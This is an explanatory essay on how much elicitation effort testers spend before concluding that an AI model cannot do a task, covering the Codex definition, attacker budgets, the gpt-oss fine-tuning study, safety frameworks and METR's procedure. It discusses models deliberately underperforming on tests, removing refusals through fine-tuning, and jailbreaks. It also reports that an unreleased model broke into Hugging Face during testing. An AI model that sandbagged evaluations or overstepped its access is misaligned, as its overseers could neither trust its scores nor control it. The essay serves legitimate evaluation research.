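# How much effort to spend before saying an AI model cannot do a task, and what the answer assumes about latent ability

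## What it means to say that a model cannot do a task

Capability evaluations test what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can and cannot do. Companies that build large models run them, as do government institutes and nonprofit groups that check the companies' work. Testers give the model tasks, score the results and report whether it can, for example, find a flaw in software or guide a beginner through a laboratory procedure. A developer that believes its model cannot do a dangerous task has less reason to add safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, several developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

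A model's score depends partly on how hard the testers worked to get it. Researchers call this work elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, more running time or training to get a model to show an ability it already has. Every team has an elicitation budget, the most total effort it will spend before it concludes that the model cannot do the task. This limit may simply be the point at which the staff ran out of time.

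### Training a model and getting work out of it

A language model gets most of its abilities in pretraining. Bowman's *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) explains that the model processes text one word at a time and predicts the next word, and training adjusts it to give the actual next word a higher probability in similar contexts. Developers repeat this with billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, but they do not choose which skills result. Bowman compares training a larger model to buying a "mystery box", because the lab can be confident of getting valuable new abilities but can predict little about which ones.

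Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on far less data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations, which are worked examples of the task. In reinforcement learning, a person or a program scores the model's outputs, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

The other ways of getting work out of a model do not change its internals. A prompt is the text that a user or tester gives it. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns, so it can run a program, read the error message and try again. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), where AI agents had to work out how to select training data, the same model produced only plans with a weak scaffold but usable selection policies with a strong one.

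The last kind of effort is the inference budget, which is the amount of time or the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns or attempts that a model may use on a task. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of Codex, a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to write computer programs, on 164 short programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem, and 70.2% with 100 attempts per problem and automatic tests to pick out any program that worked. Current models also have a setting for how long they reason before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes capability tests at the maximum setting, "to get an upper bound", and safety tests at the lowest, where most use happens. The maximum setting may not give a true upper bound, because a better scaffold or some fine-tuning might still raise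 the score.

### Why "cannot" is harder to support than "can"

A model cannot do a task if no way of running it gets the task done. One success is therefore enough to show that the model can do the task, but failures don't prove that it cannot, because a tester has only ever tried a few of the ways to run it.

Bowman points out that one success is weak evidence of a general ability, because the model may have memorized the answer, or whoever presented the result may have chosen the best of many outputs. So the tester needs problems the model hasn't seen, and enough of them to rule out luck. Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub, which already contained solutions to many published problems.

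No comparable precaution can make a failure prove that a model is unable to do a task. A model often fails at a task and then does it correctly when someone rewords the request. Bowman's clearest case is the instruction to "think step by step", which let models do well on whole categories of mathematics and reasoning problems that they otherwise failed. GPT-3 had been in public use for several months before anyone found that it could reason in this way. A tester who declared on the day of its release that GPT-3 could not solve such problems would have been wrong, even if it had failed with every prompt the tester tried.

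A model can fail a task because it refuses to try. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal scores zero on a test of dangerous ability. OpenAI warns in its system card for GPT-6 Astra (the safety document released with the model), as quoted in *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, that refusals can make scores understate what a model can do. The company therefore detects refusals and counts them as successes. This may overstate the model's ability, but that is the safer error when the question is whether a model is dangerous.

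*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws a distinction familiar to philosophers between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is displaying it successfully. It cites an account on which a system has an ability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". We have a fair idea of what trying means for a person, but there is no settled account of what it means for a language model, so the tester's attempts to elicit the ability stand in for it.

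Failure across many different attempts is still evidence that a model cannot do a task. Bowman thought positive results on well-designed tests were much more reliable than negative ones, but also accepted that the models of 2023 seemed to have systematic weaknesses, some in matters as simple as negation, that had persisted despite good-faith efforts to get better behavior. The strength of such evidence depends on what the attempts were, which readers often don't know. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Of the full-text articles on models with a reasoning setting, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on or off. They argue that without such details, a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about one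 testing configuration.

### Too little effort and too much

Testers who stop after a few plain requests will miss real abilities, and someone else will find them later. Trying harder can reveal those abilities, but the extra effort can include training, which can give a model an ability it never had.

The general-purpose GPT models that Chen and colleagues started from solved almost none of the 164 problems. Further training on 100 billion tokens of code produced Codex, which solved 28.8%. Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that starting from a pretrained language model gave no better results than starting from scratch, although the pretrained models learned faster. They suspected that the code dataset was so large that the head start no longer mattered. If "GPT can write Python" means only that GPT would write it after this much training, then an untrained network can write Python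 too.

With unlimited training, almost any model can do almost any task for which someone can supply examples. The exceptions are tasks for which the network is too small or the training data doesn't exist. If testers said "cannot" only in those cases, they would rarely use the word, and it would describe the task or the size of the network more than the model being tested. Reporting only that a model did not do the task when asked is accurate but tells a safety team very little. To reach a useful verdict, testers have to choose a level of effort between simply asking the model and training it without limit.

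### The Codex definition

Chen and colleagues made an early attempt to choose a definition of ability. They needed one to show that Codex sometimes wrote worse code than it could. They put either correct or subtly faulty programs in the prompt before a new problem, and Codex wrote worse code after the faulty ones. Its better results after the correct programs showed what it was able to do.

An appendix to their paper counts a model as capable of a task if it has the "possibly latent" capacity to perform it, and offers two sufficient conditions:

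- Someone can get the model to do the task with better prompts, with fine-tuning that takes a "much smaller quantity of data" than pretraining did, with direct changes to the model's internals, or with any other technique that draws on abilities already latent in it and does not add new ones.
- The model can do some other task which, as the tester knows, requires this one.

This definition worked well enough in the Codex experiment, because putting a few examples in a prompt takes about as little effort as any form of elicitation. It has three problems as a general test of inability. First, a model that meets either condition is capable, but a model that meets neither may be capable too, so the definition can never establish that a model cannot do a task. Second, the catch-all at the end of the first condition is circular, because a tester must already know which techniques reveal abilities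 and which add them. Third, "much smaller" has no number attached. One percent of a trillion pretraining tokens is ten billion tokens, which is enough to teach a model a great deal about any task, and the allowance grows whenever developers pretrain on more data.

Beth Barnes, who co-wrote the paper, conceded this last point in an online discussion in 2021. Barnes described an experiment in which a tester fine-tunes a model on a harder task, such as adding three-digit numbers, and then checks whether it has improved at an easier task that the harder one involves, such as adding single digits. If the fine-tuning was minimal, an improvement suggests that the model already knew how to add single digits but had not been showing it. Barnes added that there was no precise definition of "minimal" fine-tuning, and that a clearer criterion would be good to have.

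Another participant objected to the second condition. A tester who sees only a model's outputs can't learn that the model must do one task in order to do another, because it may reach the same answer without the supposed step. The condition therefore works only with some assumption about what happens inside the model, which is usually what testers know least about.

### The budget inside the verdict

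Evaluators in practice do something simpler than the Codex definition asks. As a gloss on that practice, and not a definition that any of these works gives:

> Model M can do X at budget B if some permitted procedure that uses at most B brings its score on X to at least t.

On this reading, "cannot" always means "cannot at budget B". Raising B with nothing else changed may add to the tasks a model can do, but never removes any. A failed evaluation doesn't prove that a model cannot do a task at budget B, because that claim covers every permitted procedure within the budget and the testers will have tried only some of them. The model may be able to do the task with a procedure they didn't try, as well as with a larger budget.

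The formula leaves four choices unstated, one of which is the list of permitted procedures. A developer's safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use, with the stated aim of not underestimating the model. The reviewers gave the framework partial credit because it did not show that these efforts would match those of the people the developer was worried about. A list also needs to exclude some procedures, such as putting the answer in the prompt, which would raise any score. A scaffold that doesn't give the answer may still spell out the method, in which case the evaluation tests whether the model can carry out the method rather than find it. Testing whether the model can find the method requires a scaffold that leaves it open.

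Testers can measure effort in tokens, dollars, hours of skilled work or training examples, and the choice changes which procedures seem to take little effort. A scaffold that took an engineer three months to build would count as no effort if testers counted only training examples. The Codex definition limits the amount of data used for fine-tuning but sets no limit on prompt engineering.

People argue most openly about the size of the budget. The pass mark t gets less attention but can matter just as much. Chen and colleagues show three sample problems on which a single attempt by Codex succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Whether Codex counts as able to solve the third depends on the pass mark. It fails 199 times in 200, but in 100 independent attempts the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%, which may be good enough for someone who can check the results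 and discard the failures.

An invented example puts the four choices together. Suppose that an evaluator tests a model on some task, sets the pass mark at 50%, and gets these scores:

| What the evaluator does (invented) | Score | At a pass mark of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Simply asks | 4% | cannot |
| Adds a scaffold | 20% | cannot |
| Fine-tunes on 10 demonstrations | 35% | cannot |
| Fine-tunes on 1,000 demonstrations | 60% | can |
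| Fine-tunes on 10 million demonstrations | 95% | can |

Every row starts with the same model. An evaluator limited to 10 demonstrations reports that it cannot do the task, one who can use 1,000 reports that it can, and neither has made a mistake. With a pass mark of 15%, an evaluator would have reported that the model can do the task as soon as the scaffold was in place. That lower mark is defensible, because if each attempt with the scaffold has an independent one-in-five chance of success, a user who makes ten attempts and can recognize a good result will get one about 89% of the time.

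If a model can do a task after training on 10 demonstrations, most people would say the training mostly brought out something already there. They would say that 10 million demonstrations taught the model the task, and they would be unsure about 1,000. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that a gain after further training does not by itself show whether the training created an ability or made an existing one more reliable, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a way to measure the difference. Researchers who want to define a model's latent knowledge, meaning what it in some sense knows but does not report, by the effort needed to extract it have to draw a similar line. They also struggle to justify where they draw it.

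## Deciding whose effort the budget stands for

A tester who reports that a model failed at a task is usually predicting that other people would also fail to get the model to do it. The elicitation budget stands for the effort of those people, the reference party. A company that sells a coding assistant may want to know whether its customers could use it to find security flaws in software. A government may want to know whether a foreign intelligence service could do so with a stolen copy. A week of testing by two engineers might be enough effort to answer the company's question but far too little to answer the government's.

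### Who the reference party could be

An ordinary user, who reaches the model through an app and types in requests, takes the least effort to match. Testers write prompts as a customer would and use the tools and settings that customers get. This is sensible for a company that wants to know whether a product will be useful, or what harm it might do by accident, but it works poorly for rare and severe harms because the people who cause those are not typical users. A large crowd of users will also find things that a typical user would not, as happened with GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning.

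An attacker with a copy of the model's weights can do much more. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model outside the developer's control and train it further. The attacker may have stolen them, or the developer may have published them. The case for testing against this attacker is that one success is enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the Claude developer's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, covers both theft of the weights and misuse of the company's products.

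The size of the budget still depends on which attacker it stands for. One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns people with something like an undergraduate science degree who want a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Another concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs that wants a new type. Tests that rule out success for the first group may be far too weak to rule it out for the second.

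The developer itself is a third candidate. A test result has to hold until the next test, and in the meantime the developer's own staff keep improving the model. OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it combines frequent automated evaluations with slower "deep dives" by experts. Anthropic decided in October 2024 to repeat its full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training scale that also counts better algorithms) or after six months of improvements made since training. It had previously used three months, but found that teams spent time running frequent evaluations when they could have been improving the evaluations. The drawback of the longer interval is that testers must now allow for six months of their colleagues' future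 work.

Developers are also the first people exposed to a model they have underestimated. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing the model but not monitoring it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

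After a model is released, the wider research community keeps finding better prompts, scaffolds and training methods for years. Anyone who wants a lasting verdict on what the model cannot do has to allow for these improvements without knowing in advance what they will be.

Finally, the budget may stand for the effort of the model itself, trying its best. This matters when the concern is that a model might act harmfully without being asked. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage inside an AI company or a government. As one kind of evidence for safety, it suggests an assessment showing that the models cannot commit irreversible sabotage, which generally means sabotage that nobody notices. Such an assessment has to describe what the model could do by its own efforts, and a tester's prompts are only a substitute for those.

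Even with the pass mark fixed at 50%, the invented scores in the last section lead to different answers for different parties. An ordinary user with a good scaffold gets 20%, so for that user the model cannot do the task. A small group that steals the weights but can find only 10 demonstrations gets 35%, which is also a fail. A richer attacker who pays experts to write 1,000 demonstrations gets 60%, so for that attacker the model can do the task. The scores don't settle the question for the research community, which might invent a method that isn't among those scored. They also don't settle it for the model itself, because if it was holding back, the 4% it scored when simply asked measures its cooperation more than its ability.

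### What people could make a model do, and what it might do unasked

Testers may use elicitation to estimate an upper limit on what people could make a model do by prompting it, building tools for it or training it. They may also use it to estimate an upper limit on what the model might do in deployment when no one is trying to misuse it, but something in its everyday inputs sets off behavior that never appeared in testing. The two aims are easy to confuse because testers use much the same techniques for both.

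A developer that uses a model to write its own software may worry about backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses that let an intruder in. If the developer fears a malicious employee, it can hire a red team (testers who act as attackers) to plant as many backdoors as they can using the model. If it fears the model itself, it needs a version of the model that plants backdoors whenever it sees a chance, so the developer can measure how many get through. In both cases the developer tests a stand-in for a threat it cannot test directly, and the result is reliable only if the stand-in is at least as dangerous as the real threat.

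If the attackers are human, a red team's effort can be checked against theirs by comparing labor and skill. Suppose the worry is a lone extremist with some training in biology, and the red team is forty biologists and programmers working full time for three months. The red team has more hours, more knowledge and probably better equipment, so if it cannot get the model to do the task, the extremist very likely can't either. New techniques don't change this comparison much, because the red team can read any paper the extremist can. The red team has to stay better than the attackers it stands for, but it doesn't have to be better than every researcher in the world.

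The comparison assumes that the model and its surroundings stay fixed. If a developer later connects the model to laboratory equipment, or a much better scaffold appears, the red team's result describes a setup that no longer exists. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the tests as methods improve and add safeguards if the scores rise, but it has to notice the change in time.

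Testers' labor is a much worse guide to what a model might do unasked. Doubling the red team doesn't make it twice as good a substitute for the effort a model isn't making. A model may have ways of doing a task that no tester would think of, because it has read far more than any of them and can make thousands of attempts without tiring. If testers train it to imitate human demonstrations, they may push it toward a method that works well for people and badly for the model. For some time, testers can compensate by taking longer, such as by spending a week producing or grading an answer that the model writes in five minutes. That stops working once the model's answer is at least as good as what an expert can produce in a week.

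A developer has to rely on evidence about the model instead of a headcount. It might argue that the model is too weak to plan deliberate underperformance, or that its scores are in line with the trend from earlier models. Alternatively, the developer might train the model on the task, so that the model earns less reward if it holds back, and then argue that the training worked.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much can depend on this kind of argument. Its case about dangerous behavior by the company's own models starts with the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation it lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes. Comparing a red team with a terrorist group would not help settle whether they are.

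### Open weights and the missing stand-in

Comparing labor and skill works because the attackers are few and the developer can keep watching them. Neither is true once the developer publishes the model's weights. Anyone, including people with better ideas than the developer's staff, can then work on the model for as long as copies exist. No company can hire a red team stronger than the whole field of machine learning, and the field will be stronger in three years.

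The developer can still repeat its tests after release as methods improve. But if it learns that the model has become dangerous, it cannot recall the copies or add safeguards to them.

People can also build on each other's work when they attack an open model. One skilled person can remove the refusals and post the altered model for everyone else to download. If the model runs on a company's servers instead, each attacker has to get past the safeguards, and the company can close a gap once it finds it. A novice's real budget for an open model therefore includes the work of every expert who has shared an altered copy. This makes it hard to say what a novice could do with the model, even when a safety rule covers only novices.

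A developer might try to forecast how far later methods will raise the model's scores and set its limits accordingly. Such forecasts are uncertain, and an error matters more when the release is irreversible. The developer might instead ask what the release would add to the models that people can already download. That question is easier to answer because it requires comparing existing models, not estimating the most that people could ever get out of the new one. But the answer doesn't show whether the new model is safe, because a dangerous model may add very little danger if every open model is already dangerous.

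### Giving testers an advantage over users

Even when the weights stay private, users can spend far more time on a model than its testers did. If 20 people test a model for four weeks, at 40 hours a week, they spend 3,200 hours. If a million people each use it for an hour in the week after its release, they spend more than 300 times as long. Most of them want help with recipes or homework, so this ratio overstates how much more time users spend looking for dangerous uses. Still, testers who have only what users have should expect to miss things that users will find.

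Testers can make up for some of this with advantages that users lack. The most common is access to a version of the model without refusal training, often called a "helpful-only" model. Users may need thousands of attempts to find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Testers with a helpful-only model can skip that search and spend all their time testing whether the model can do the task. The developer can also let testers fine-tune the model when users will not be able to, or give them a larger inference budget than any customer is likely to pay for. If the model still fails, that is some reason to think people without those advantages will fail too.

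How far an advantage such as removing refusals can make up for testers having fewer hours than users depends on why the model failed. Removing refusals doesn't help a model that fails because its scaffold is poor, and a user may have a better one. Nobody knows how to calculate how large the advantage must be to outweigh the difference in hours. Developers also have practical reasons to limit the advantage they give testers, since separate versions of a model cost money to make and outside testers may not get access to them. A developer's own staff may also be using the model before any of these tests begin.

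For an open model, most of these advantages disappear. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals and fine-tune the model, so a tester who does the same is only matching what others can do. The developer may still have more money, better data, more skilled staff or better training software than the attackers it has in mind.

### OpenAI's imagined attacker

OpenAI had to choose a budget on those terms in August 2025, when it was preparing to publish the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, objected that developers of earlier open models had often estimated harm by counting how many unsafe requests the released model refused. That count is of little use for predicting what an attacker's version of the model could do, because an attacker can train the refusals away. So the researchers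 described an attacker and worked on the model themselves with that attacker's budget.

Their attacker has technical expertise, knows machine learning, has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning and can collect data in the dangerous field. The attacker can also afford a lot of computing (their example is a seven-figure sum in US dollars), but cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Anyone who could would presumably have little need of OpenAI's model.

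The team trained gpt-oss further with the same reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. They trained one version to stop refusing and others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They ran them all at the highest reasoning setting. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought gpt-oss was far below the level of concern and that this kind of training was unlikely to bring it close.

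Removing the refusals made a large difference on one biology evaluation with long written answers. The version meant for release scored zero because it refused, while the specially trained version scored above the human expert baseline. Testing only the release version would have missed this ability. The extra training did not help equally on every task, and the model remained below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols even after training aimed at that weakness.

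Other kinds of effort added little. On two biology evaluations, taking the most common answer to each question from several copies of the model did not raise the score. In cybersecurity, the team briefly tried supervised fine-tuning and scaffolding and found them minimally effective.

Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of open and closed models. The open group was DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking and Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that seemed to be a DeepSeek model adapted for web browsing. A helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 represented what an attacker might get from a closed model through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts.

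In OpenAI's own biology tests, the trained gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on one evaluation and worse on the rest. In tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. It was generally the most capable of the open models, though on most of the biology tests some existing open model scored at or near the level gpt-oss had reached before its special training.

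OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its rules require safeguards before release. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, reviewed the study and concluded that even with this training, gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, without substantially advancing the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

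The study makes clear whose effort it covers, which is an unusual strength in a negative result. Its comparison with other open models also errs on the side of caution. The team gave the special training only to gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from rival models and, if anything, overstated what gpt-oss would add. The comparison with o3 is less secure. It shows that gpt-oss is below High only if o3 really was, and that earlier verdict depended on its own elicitation budget.

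The imagined attacker also combines a budget that a wealthy criminal group could afford, and that is small for a state, with the skill and software of a leading AI company, which few real attackers have. The extra skill probably makes up for much of the missing money. It cannot make up for methods invented after August 2025, and people who have those methods now can still get the weights.

This attacker also doesn't match OpenAI's rule, because the High level in biology concerns help to novices and this attacker is not one. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, so they treat the result as an upper limit on help to novices. That seems right for a novice working alone. But if a novice downloads a copy of the model that an expert has altered, the study's attacker is the more relevant comparison, and the margin is smaller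 than it appears.

### What current rules require

Four of the main safety rules leave much open about whose effort the budget should represent, though such rules could settle the choice for everyone who follows them. None of the four sets an amount of compute, data or money that testers must spend on elicitation.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, had testers use 1% of compute for elicitation and leave a sixfold buffer for scaling. Anthropic dropped both figures in October 2024, explaining that specific methods may go out of date and that the science was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It replaced them with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, along with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change the results.

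The change has some merit. If the 1% was a share of the compute used to train the model, the budget grew with Anthropic's spending and had no connection to any attacker's. A share of compute also leaves open how testers should use it. Anthropic (2026), in its log of policy updates, reports that some of its evaluations during the first year lacked basic techniques such as asking the model to reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts, though the company thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. A team could meet the 1% rule and leave out methods that any competent attacker would use. An outsider could, however, check whether the team had met the rule.

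Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a fuller rule. Version 2.2, in force from May 2025 until February 2026, required testers to assume that attackers could jailbreak the model or steal its weights, and to use models without safety training. Testers also had to consider how much a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting, and to do at least some basic fine-tuning themselves.

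Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2, contains no such rule. Its thresholds describe the attackers that worry Anthropic, but it mentions matching their efforts only in the record of the 2024 change. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to publish its evaluation results and reasoning every three to six months. The nearest thing to a budget is in the threshold for automating AI research, under which a model counts as able to replace the company's researchers and research engineers if it can do so at no more than five times the cost. That limits the cost of running the finished system but doesn't specify how much effort testers should make before concluding that no such system exists.

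Anthropic chose the looser text because it would rather make a full argument for safety than follow a list that may be out of date. Outside reviewers could then object if the testing was too weak. But the policy guarantees an outside review only if the trust that helps govern the company asks for one, or if a report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

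OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more specific about whose effort elicitation should represent. Evaluators must approximate what the adversary in each threat model could get out of the model, using a version that almost never refuses and the best scaffolds available. They must also account for the access people will have, which includes fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to publish the weights. The adversary changes with the threshold. In biology, the "High" threshold concerns help to novices, while a model can reach the higher "Critical" threshold by helping an expert develop a new threat. In cybersecurity, a model with tools can reach Critical by working without a human. If a model might be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI plans to find a method that overcomes this or use a cautious upper estimate of its score.

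The framework also treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of it, objects that these evaluations are meant to find an upper limit. Both points are correct, but a company that releases a model because attempts to elicit a capability failed is treating the result as an upper limit, even if it calls it a lower bound.

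OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. The existing thresholds still applied on September 1, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. The company described what Astra could do "with the right tools and access". That wording is clear enough for a positive verdict, since someone only has to supply the tools once to show the ability. If a negative verdict used it, readers wouldn't know which tools or whose access it covered.

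Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, testers try to give a model scaffolding and other additions so that the tests reflect the systems people are likely to build with it. They are therefore mostly trying to match the effort of a different group, later builders, whether or not those builders mean harm. The framework does not specifically require fine-tuning.

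The safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines the two approaches. Companies can sign the code to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must match at least the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to each risk, as well as the scaffolds and tools they expect in normal use. The chapter lists fine-tuning, prompt engineering and changes to the inference budget as suitable techniques. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released a template for company safety frameworks, an earlier edition of which followed a draft of the code. The template includes standards for qualified evaluation teams and adequate resources, both of which affect whether testers can match misuse actors or normal users.

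| Rules | Whose effort testers must match | Is fine-tuning required? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No one's, though the thresholds describe attackers | No |
| OpenAI, version 2 | The adversary in each threat model | Yes, if the weights will be public |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | People who build systems with the model | Not specifically |
| EU code, safety chapter | Relevant misuse actors, and expected users | Listed as a suitable technique |

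A rule that testers match the adversary's effort can keep up with new methods, unlike a fixed percentage. But outsiders can't tell whether a company has followed the rule unless the company says what resources it thinks the adversary has. Wallace and colleagues did this for gpt-oss in a few sentences, so a reader who thinks their attacker should have had ten times the money, or another year of research to draw on, can dispute that specific assumption.

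## Spending effort on prompts, tools and running time

Once testers have decided whose effort the budget represents, they have to decide what to spend it on. METR published guidelines for this in March 2024. It wrote them for tests of autonomous work, in which a model uses a computer over many steps to finish a task, but in principle the procedure applies to any ability.

METR wanted a score that covers what people could get out of a model with moderate further work, without making the testers do all of that work. It therefore looks at why a model failed. If other people would easily fix the cause, the failure should not count as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

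### METR's procedure

Testers divide their tasks into a development set and a test set. They can study the development tasks and adjust the model and scaffold to do better on them, but only the test tasks count toward the score. This guards against changes that help only with a few familiar tasks. If the model scores much higher on the development tasks than on the test tasks, the testers have probably made such changes.

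For basic elicitation, testers at a minimum fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. The scaffold must let the model reason in writing before it acts, run commands and see the results, and keep working when the record of the run exceeds the amount of text it can read at once. If testers have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the one that performs best. A new model that is noticeably worse at these basics than older models needs more elicitation before testing begins.

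The testers then run the model on the development tasks, read through what it did and sort its failures into three kinds:

- Spurious failures have little to do with what the model is able to do. A bug cuts off the end of the instructions, for example, or the model refuses on ethical grounds. It may also do half the job and suggest that someone else finish it, or hand in an answer unchecked with most of its token budget left.
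- Real failures have no obvious fix. The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept, or it cannot make use of information from earlier in the run.
- Trade-offs are easy to fix on any one task, but the fix may do harm on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens before it finishes. Telling it to check less would help on that task and hurt on tasks where care pays off.

The kind of failure determines what testers do about it:

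| Kind of failure | On development tasks | On test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Fix or patch every one | Fix it and rerun, patch the run and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | Try in good faith to remove it with training or a better scaffold | Normally leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | Look for a fix that also works on other tasks, or decide to patch this type wherever it appears | Patch it if that was the decision, otherwise leave it as a failure |

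Testers repeat this loop until they have dealt with every spurious failure on the development tasks. They can then stop once they have addressed all the major types of failure that remain or, if new types keep appearing, the five most important causes. Without such a rule the work might never end, because an agent that no longer crashes at the third step may reach the tenth and fail there for a new reason.

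The limit of five causes is a convention. It caps how many causes the testers must address but not how long they work on each, so a team can follow the rule whether it gives each cause an afternoon or a month. An outside reviewer can at least read the records of the test runs and confirm that every failure has an explanation and that the rule allowed the testers to leave it unfixed. METR also asks the team to make closing declarations about its result and any safety margin it has added.

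### What makes a failure "not real"

In sorting failures, METR assumes that a failure is not real if a small, general fix removes it. METR defines a small fix as a bug fix, a little work on the scaffold or a relatively small amount of training data, and a general fix as one that also works on practically all other tasks.

According to METR, a model's bad habit is more likely to be spurious rather than real if an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject could spot and correct it, and if it recurs and usually errs in the same direction. A sentence in the prompt may correct a model that always assumes tasks are easier than they are, but no single sentence will help one that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens an approach will take, and METR classes that failure as real.

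Asking for a general fix improves on the Codex definition, because putting the answer in the prompt is a very small fix but works on only one task, so it doesn't show that the failure was spurious. However, neither METR's "relatively small" nor the Codex definition's "much smaller" is defined with a number.

Another problem with defining a real failure as one without an obvious fix is that what is obvious depends on what people know. By METR's definition, GPT-3's reasoning failures went from real to spurious when people discovered the step-by-step prompt, although the model had not changed. METR's categories therefore depend on current elicitation methods as well as the model. That is acceptable for a budget meant to represent what people could soon do with known methods, but it makes the categories a poor basis for saying what a model will never do.

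Counting a refused run as a success also assumes that nothing else would have stopped the model. A model that refuses at the first step might have failed at the second. Like OpenAI's practice of scoring refusals as successes, this may overstate the model's ability and so mislead a customer who wants to know whether the model is useful.

METR said it had not yet carried out a full evaluation using this scheme. It also had not confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure are natural groups or that they respond to effort as it expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

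Sorting failed runs can change a result considerably, as a later case shows. METR now reports a model's ability mainly as a time horizon, the length of task that the model is predicted to complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025. When METR staff read through failed runs, they found seven faulty tasks, which had ambiguous instructions or required something the agent didn't have. Leaving those tasks out raised the estimate to 3 hours and 28 minutes.

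METR warned that this correction is biased because the staff looked for faults only in failed runs, and faults can also make a wrong answer pass. The change was small compared with the statistical uncertainty (1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes). The correction also raised the estimate for the earlier GPT-5 by about the same proportion, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.

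METR still broadly follows the 2024 procedure. According to its regularly updated page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set, up to a limit on tokens and time, and check afterwards whether the token limit was high enough. This usually takes at least one to two weeks, some of which can be lost to broken infrastructure or faulty tasks. That is a modest amount of effort if the result is meant to represent everything users will try.

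### What better tools and prompts have added

METR published a companion study to its guidelines that tried to measure how much elicitation improves a model's performance. The strongest model tested was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the scores are out of date, but the study is still a rare case in which testers added one kind of effort at a time and measured each gain.

METR ran a series of agents on 195 tasks, which included writing programs, repairing servers and answering hard questions using the web. The first agent used GPT-4 straight from pretraining, in a simple scaffold with an example of how an agent behaves, and solved 5% of the tasks. The same scaffold reached 30% with the version OpenAI released in June 2023, which had gone through post-training (the fine-tuning that follows pretraining). That gain was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's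 best scaffold.

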